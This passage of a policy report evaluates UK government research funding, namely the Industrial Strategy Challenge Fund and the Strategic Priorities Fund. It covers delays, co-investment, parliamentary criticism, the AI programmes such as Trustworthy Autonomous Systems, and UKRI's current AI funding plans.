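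The results look far better than those for robotics. Participating companies' median yearly research spending rose from £100,000 to £605,000, while unsuccessful applicants' rose from £76,000 to £110,000. About 84% of participants had a new or improved product or service. During the programme, 22% of participants secured outside investment, compared with 7% of unsuccessful applicants.

The samples are small, with 34 successful and 48 unsuccessful applicants in the last survey. UKRI had also tried to pick the best applicants, so the winners would probably do better even if the grants had no effect. The companies expected their new products to bring in a total of £84 million a year, with a median of about £450,000, but they had reason to be optimistic.

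Innovate UK's follow-on programme funded 68 projects and also covered financial technology, according to its *Next Generation Professional and Financial Services Programme* (2025).

### What the auditors found

By January 2021 UKRI had spent £1.2 billion of the Fund's £3.0 billion, on 1,613 projects. Companies were keen to apply, and about one bid in four succeeded in the 61 competitions for which the National Audit Office had data.

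UKRI's *Tackling challenges, building prosperity* gives different totals, with £1.9 billion "invested" in 1,111 projects. The larger sum is probably what UKRI had promised rather than what it had paid, and the lower project count may exclude the 596 early projects.

By June 2020 or January 2021 (the auditors give both dates), industry had contributed £567 million, a fifth of its £2.8 billion target. UKRI still expected to reach the target, partly because the newer challenges had stricter terms. Companies had to put in 45p for each pound of public money in the first wave and £1.50 in the third. BEIS had raised the requirement so that the same public money could fund more challenges.

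This may have driven away small companies. Firms with fewer than 50 staff made up 44% of participants in the second wave and 31% in the third, while the share of large companies rose from 20% to 29%. UKRI found the same shift among applicants, so its assessors do not seem to have favoured large firms.

The auditors were most critical of the delays. In the third wave, getting from the call for ideas to an approved business case took 72 weeks. Companies that then applied for a project grant waited an average of 31 weeks for an offer, and 53 in the slowest case. Together, the two stages took about two years on average. The two AI challenges avoided the longest delays because BEIS had picked robotics quickly and the second wave took 43 weeks.

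There were several causes:

- Officials in BEIS, ministers in BEIS, officials in the Treasury and ministers in the Treasury approved the business cases one after another.
- UKRI's early business cases were weak, and BEIS and the Treasury sent the second-wave case back for more work on objectives and value for money.
- In the third wave the Secretary of State decided to fund more challenges than UKRI had proposed, without more public money. UKRI had to go back to industry to ask for larger contributions, which took another six weeks.
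- UKRI was short of staff. In June 2019, 103 of the 186 posts it needed for the Fund were vacant. It took 37 weeks on average to appoint a permanent challenge director, partly because few people had experience of both science and industry and UKRI could not freely set their pay.

UKRI began work in April 2018, just as the second wave was starting. Its procedures and the Fund's were sometimes developed at the same time, according to a process evaluation published by UKRI (2023).

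The delays led to underspending. By March 2020 UKRI had spent £1,024 million of a £1,146 million budget, or 11% less than planned. New challenges were especially slow to start. In 2019-20 UKRI left unspent 84% of the money it had set aside for challenges approved that year.

### Parliament's criticisms and the government's reply

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the auditors' reports, questioned the heads of BEIS and UKRI on 4 March 2021 (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021) and published its conclusions that April. The government accepted five of the committee's seven recommendations and rejected the other two (UK Government, *Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund*).

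| The committee's criticism | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| UKRI did not focus enough on what the Fund should deliver | Accepted. It would set out the expected effects on jobs and the economy by October 2021 |
| UKRI held no claim on intellectual property from the projects, which might not protect taxpayers | Accepted. It would review the policy |
| BEIS had no clear plan for raising national research spending to 2.4% of GDP by 2027 | Rejected. It pointed to existing plans and a coming innovation strategy |
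| The share of smaller companies had fallen | Accepted. It would consider more flexible co-investment rules |
| UKRI was not doing enough to attract successful bids from across the country | Accepted. It would look into the causes |
| Slow funding could put businesses off | Accepted. It would consider simpler approvals for future challenges |
| BEIS and the Treasury gave UKRI too little freedom to manage the Fund efficiently | Rejected. It would deal with the matter in the 2021 spending review |

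The last two replies are somewhat inconsistent. The government agreed to speed up approvals but would not commit to an early review of its own controls, which were one of the main reasons approvals were slow. But it accepted that the problem existed and disagreed mainly about when to deal with it.

The government conceded that the emphasis on matching money may have led UKRI to take fewer risks and to give established industries a larger role. This matters for AI because many AI companies are young and have little cash. In its defence, the government said that 73% of the non-academic organisations in the next generation services challenge had never taken part in a UKRI project before. But that challenge was in the second wave, before the terms became stricter, and its participants put in only about 46p for each pound of grant.

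### Did the Fund raise business research spending?

The first of the Fund's five objectives was to get companies to invest more in research. For several years, UKRI's indicator for this was the share of the research councils' part of the Fund that went to joint projects between companies and universities. This share could rise without any company spending more on research, so it did not really measure the objective. BEIS had also set no targets at the start, so nobody could say whether a result was good enough.

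The final *Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (Puri, Urwick and colleagues, 2025) matched companies that had won project funding with unsuccessful applicants of similar age, size and sector. By the third year, the winners had raised 57% more outside investment than the matched companies, and among small firms the difference was 79%. The differences in the first two years were smaller and could have been due to chance. Puri and colleagues attribute to the Fund about £1.2 billion of the £3.6 billion that the winners raised over three years.

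This is good evidence that the Fund helped companies raise money, but not about research spending, since a company can spend new investment on sales staff or offices. The matching also can't fully account for the quality of the proposals, which UKRI judged when it chose the winners.

Puri and colleagues also report £6.25 billion of co-investment, more than double the target. They call it private in their summary, but in the body of the report they say it came from both private and public sources. The figure therefore overstates how much extra research companies paid for, because it includes public money and because some companies would have done part of the research anyway.

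Analysis of the whole Fund's effects on business performance, and of its value for money, was left to a further phase in 2026, which was still to come when UKRI published a summary of the findings in June (UKRI, *Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund*, 2026).

The best current estimate of how Innovate UK's grants affect research spending comes from Smart Grants, an open competition outside the Fund in which companies could propose a project on any subject, including AI. UKRI (2026) estimates that winning a grant raised a company's yearly research spending by 5.4% and its research employment by 7.1%, compared with companies that Innovate UK had turned down. The effects lasted at least four years.

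An increase of 5.4% is much smaller than the sixfold growth among the AI services companies. Even allowing for the very low base those companies started from, most of their growth would probably have happened without the grants. The Smart Grants figure may not apply to the Fund, because it is an average across all subjects and the Fund had different terms.

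## What did the Strategic Priorities Fund add, and how are AI priorities set now?

The Strategic Priorities Fund paid for 34 research programmes, three of them mainly about AI. Like the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, it drew on the National Productivity Investment Fund, but it put far less money into business. Only £17 million of the £697 million in project awards went through Innovate UK, while EPSRC handled £222 million, more than any other council.

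### The gap between the councils

The Fund grew out of Nurse's proposal for a common fund. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), which UKRI commissioned, traces the Fund's three aims to weaknesses that Nurse had identified in the research system. The system was slow to respond to new problems because councils had committed their budgets years ahead. It also handled interdisciplinary work badly, and councils and government departments knew too little about each other's research.

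According to UKRI's business case for the Fund, a fourth problem was that councils were underinvesting in projects of about £10 million to £15 million, because larger and more complex projects were riskier and harder for several funders to coordinate. An AI programme that needed computer scientists, lawyers and a transport ministry could easily miss out on funding for these reasons.

The Strategic Priorities Fund gave UKRI money that belonged to no council or department and became available between spending reviews. Technopolis found that councils were less possessive about this money than about their own budgets, and more willing to back the best idea even if another council's researchers would benefit. Twenty-eight of the fund's 34 programmes were worth £10 million or more.

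### How programmes won their money

Only the councils and six public research bodies, such as the Met Office, could bid for a programme. Universities could not, but researchers then competed for grants within the programmes that won. The first wave, in 2018, gave £334 million to 15 programmes, and the second, in 2019, gave £497 million to 19.

Rosemberg and Brown (2021) reviewed the bids and the selection panels' minutes in *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Baseline and Interim Process Evaluation*. Nearly half of the 71 bids succeeded. Bidders had 500 words to explain how their programme would meet the Fund's objectives, and most attached a letter of support from a department's chief scientific adviser. Some of these letters were only a paragraph or two long, and every panel member the evaluators interviewed complained about them.

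UKRI had planned to score the bids and give the panel a ranked list, but did not do so in either wave. The panel discussed the bids instead. In the first wave, discussion of each bid was short, and the minutes contain no explicit mention of the Fund's objectives. One member said of a bid, "I liked it but am content to be overruled!" Discussion was fuller in the second wave, although the 14 pages of notes contain only six references to government priorities and five to work across disciplines.

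The first wave was hurried because UKRI had to spend some of the money in 2018-19. Many councils put forward ideas they had already developed, which were "looking for a home". Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a second-wave programme that academics had first proposed to EPSRC, probably fits this description too. Ready-made ideas can be good, but the Fund was supposed to encourage new partnerships, which take time to form.

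For the second wave, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, organised a better way to set priorities:

1. The departments' chief scientific advisers pooled their research priorities and arrived at a list of about 80.
2. They compared it with about 80 ideas from the councils and found around 50 areas of overlap.
3. After more meetings with UKRI and 11 departments, they settled on 18 priority proposals in two tiers.
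4. The panel took the list into account and funded 14 of the 18.

The Commons committee had wanted more detail about how UKRI made such decisions, but the minutes suggest there was little to publish. The committee had also worried about the councils' influence. The portfolio table in Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) shows that a council led or jointly led every programme except the National Timing Centre. Councils therefore had most of the influence over which ideas were put forward, though departments had considerable influence over which ones were funded in the second wave.

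Winning programmes still had to write a full business case. Approval took four to five months on average, and reportedly more than a year for at least one programme. Programmes could not announce their funding until the business case was approved and a minister had made an announcement. This made it harder to keep partners interested or prepare researchers for the first calls.

### The AI programmes

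| Programme | Budget | Lead council | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Data Science for Science, Engineering, Health and Government | £38.8m | EPSRC | Applying AI in research and public services |
| Living with Machines | £9.2m | Arts and Humanities Research Council | Using AI to study the Industrial Revolution |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | £34m | EPSRC | Making autonomous systems safe and reliable |
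| **Total** | **£82m** | | |

The three programmes came to about a tenth of the Fund. The official "artificial intelligence" theme in UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund* has almost the same total, £78 million, but covers a different set of programmes. It includes £30 million for protecting internet-connected devices from cyberattack and leaves out Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which is listed under the "productivity and technical" theme. Neither total includes AI projects within other programmes, such as one that used AI to study changes in how farmers use land.

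The first two programmes went to the Alan Turing Institute and its partners, on top of the institute's core funding. The larger one, usually known as AI for Science and Government, had four subjects, according to the University of Oxford's *New data science and AI research project after £48 million government funding*. Researchers were to build "digital twins" (working digital replicas of physical systems) for engineering and urban planning, help doctors detect illness and plan treatment, analyse the large amounts of data from scientific research, and develop technical tools and ethical foundations for criminal justice. The institute also had a group of projects on the environment.

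A 2023 review of the programme, cited by Technopolis, counted 235 partner organisations, 29% of them in the public sector. By April 2023 the researchers had reported 80 contributions to policy and practice, of which 37 were public engagement, 31 were influences on professional practice and 12 were citations. Public engagement is weak evidence of influence on policy, so the total is a better measure of the researchers' activity than of changes in what the government did. The programme also produced three companies, one of which, Pometry, raised £2.1 million and employs 12 people.

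In Living with Machines, data scientists from the institute worked with historians, linguists and British Library curators for five years. They developed methods for searching digitised historical collections on a large scale, and used them to study how mechanisation changed people's lives. The project's leaders dropped the usual hierarchy early on and let junior researchers run parts of the work.

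In a survey for the mid-term evaluation, 80% of respondents said that this way of working was very effective at creating a good environment for people from different disciplines. A favourable answer was to be expected, because the respondents were the project's own researchers, advisers and partners. Nearly all of them also mentioned how hard it is to get an academic job with mainly interdisciplinary publications, and the team published in single-discipline journals to protect its younger members' careers. UKRI could pay for a mixed team for five years, but most of its members would then need jobs in ordinary university departments.

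### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

This programme was the most closely connected to AI safety. At £34 million, it was slightly larger than Responsible AI UK and nearly three times the likely share of the two doctoral centres on safe and accountable AI. Its partners at the time of the award included the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Transport and the national security side of the Cabinet Office.

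An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human control, such as a self-driving vehicle. UKRI wanted research on how to design such systems and check that they do what they should, so that they would be "safe, reliable, resilient, ethical and deployable". A hub run by Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London coordinated six research groups, called nodes. Gopal Ramchurn led the hub, and its team included Wendy Hall, co-author of the 2017 AI review. The University of Southampton says the goal is systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". These are separate problems, because people may trust an unsafe machine or refuse a safe one.

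Researchers at the security node set out to develop new ways to protect networked autonomous systems whose surroundings and uses keep changing, according to Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*. This is hard because security checks normally assume engineers know roughly where and how a system will operate. The node published its final report, TAS-S (2024), in October 2024.

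Other work was closer to law and social science. UKRI (2021) ran a £3 million competition for research on who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. It offered £400,000 to £700,000 per project, enough for four to seven projects. Applicants had to combine disciplines, particularly from the social sciences, arts and humanities. For the hub, King's College London reviewed policy on several technologies, covering safety, accountability, biased data and public acceptance.

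At a workshop for the hub, experts from industry and universities were asked what makes people trust automated systems. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) reported that trust is a "distributed concern", meaning it depends on a web of relationships. On this view, engineers cannot make people trust a system just by improving it, because users also have to trust others, presumably including the company behind it and whoever regulates it.

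The clearest sign of influence on government is the Department for Transport's 2025 AI action plan, which drew on information from the hub. The hub also formed a partnership with Good Systems, an American research programme, and that partnership continues through Responsible AI UK. The researchers presented their results at a two-day event in London in March 2024, according to the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024).

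None of this shows whether autonomous systems became safer. Technopolis could draw on separate reviews for the other two AI programmes, but most of what it reports about this one comes from interviews with officials and data on its research teams.

### What the final evaluation found

To evaluate the whole Fund, Technopolis consulted over 280 people, including programme leaders, advisers and officials, between March and July 2025. It also analysed 4,277 papers from the Fund's projects and compared them with other British research.

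The scores below adjust for differences between fields. The last column covers papers that the same researchers published before they joined the Fund.

| Measure | The Fund's papers | All UKRI papers | All UK papers | Same researchers, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations by other researchers | 1.65 | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| Citations in policy documents | 1.71 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Mix of disciplines among authors | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.32 |

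The Fund's papers scored above the UKRI and UK averages on all three measures. But the last column suggests much of the lead came from picking researchers who were already widely cited and used to working across disciplines. Their academic citation score rose by only about 4% after they joined.

The result for policy documents is stronger. The researchers' earlier work already scored above average, but their papers for the Fund scored clearly higher. A stricter comparison is with papers the same people wrote on other projects after they joined. Those scored 1.51, which would mean that about 60% of the Fund's lead over UKRI came from the people and 40% from something about the Fund. That split is rough, since contacts made through the Fund could also have helped the other papers. Close involvement by departments is a plausible reason for the 40%, because officials who helped design a programme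 are more likely to read its results.

The evidence that the Fund attracted more interdisciplinary proposals is weaker. About 46% of its applications covered two or more fields, compared with 44% elsewhere in UKRI. In computing, which includes most AI, the Fund's share was lower, at 48% compared with 60% elsewhere. Technopolis still concluded that the Fund had helped to increase high-quality interdisciplinary research, partly because its programmes involved many kinds of partner.

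Thirteen programmes were unfinished when Technopolis collected its evidence, and only 56% of projects had produced publications. The citation analysis includes no papers published after 2022. Most importantly, nobody can measure what would have happened without the Fund. Of the programme advisers who answered a survey, 81% agreed that their programme met government priorities that would not otherwise have been funded, but they were not neutral.

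Technopolis's judgement that the Fund was good value for money seems premature. Only five programmes had finished their final evaluations, rather than the planned 12 or more, and only four had tried to quantify their benefits. None of those four was among the three main AI programmes. For the one on connected devices, evaluators estimated economic gains of £0.7 billion to £4.4 billion, but they relied on a survey of stakeholders and warned that the analysis was not fully robust. Technopolis also did not examine the cost of the extra coordination.

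### How government priorities reach UKRI now

UKRI's business case described the Fund as a temporary measure. The "ultimate goal" was for UKRI, BEIS and other departments to coordinate research priorities across government well enough that they might no longer need a special fund. This has not happened. In May 2025 the National Audit Office found that the government's priorities for UKRI were unclear. The scientific advisers' list of 2019 showed that departments could agree on an order of priority when money depended on it, but the list applied to only one wave of one fund.

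In December 2025 UKRI moved from budgets for each council to four categories of spending. As a result, UKRI's central leadership will probably make more of the choices between AI and other subjects that EPSRC's council members made under BEIS. In that respect the change extends the idea behind the Strategic Priorities Fund, money that no council owns, from about £830 million to UKRI's whole budget. The Haldane principle still does not determine how much goes to AI.

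UKRI followed this in February 2026 with an AI strategy, backed by £1.6 billion over four years. According to reports, its AI spending will rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. These figures are not quite consistent. £1.6 billion over four years averages £400 million a year, so if spending rises to just under £400 million in the last year, the total must be less than £1.6 billion. An even rise from £300 million to £400 million, for example, would give £1.4 billion.

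One explanation is that spending starts close to £400 million and hardly rises, with rounding accounting for the difference. Another is that the £1.6 billion includes things the yearly figure leaves out, such as computing equipment or AI work in other fields. So neither the total nor four times the yearly figure is a good guide to how fast spending will grow.

£400 million a year would be about double the rough estimate of £200 million for the BEIS years, which is based on the 2021 portfolio. Inflation would account for some of the increase, and UKRI may now count different things as AI.

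### Should UKRI steer more of the money centrally?

The best argument for central steering is that councils tend to keep funding what they already fund. Nurse's complaint about old spending patterns applies to any new field, and AI also spans the fields of several councils. Research on machine learning for historians, or on safe autonomous vehicles for a transport ministry, does not fit neatly into one council's budget. The Fund's record suggests that shared money makes councils cooperate more, and that research is more useful to departments when they are involved from the start.

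But moving a decision to the centre does not make it more strategic. The Fund's first panel chose quickly from bids that councils had largely prepared already, and the winning bids were then delayed while officials and ministers approved them. Central priorities can also go out of date. UKRI chose its AI programmes in 2018 and 2019, at least three years before ChatGPT came out, and Technopolis found that government priorities could change during a programme, making it harder to interest officials in the results by the end. Researchers with open grants can change direction without waiting for another wave of funding.

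The Strategic Priorities Fund was extra money, so councils did not have to cut other work to take part. When UKRI directs more of its ordinary budget to a chosen subject, it has less to spend on others, which worried the Russell Group in 2019.

The evidence from the Fund supports paying centrally for work that several councils and departments need but none would fund alone. It gives much less support for choosing AI research questions centrally. If UKRI does more of that, it should at least score the bids and publish its reasons.
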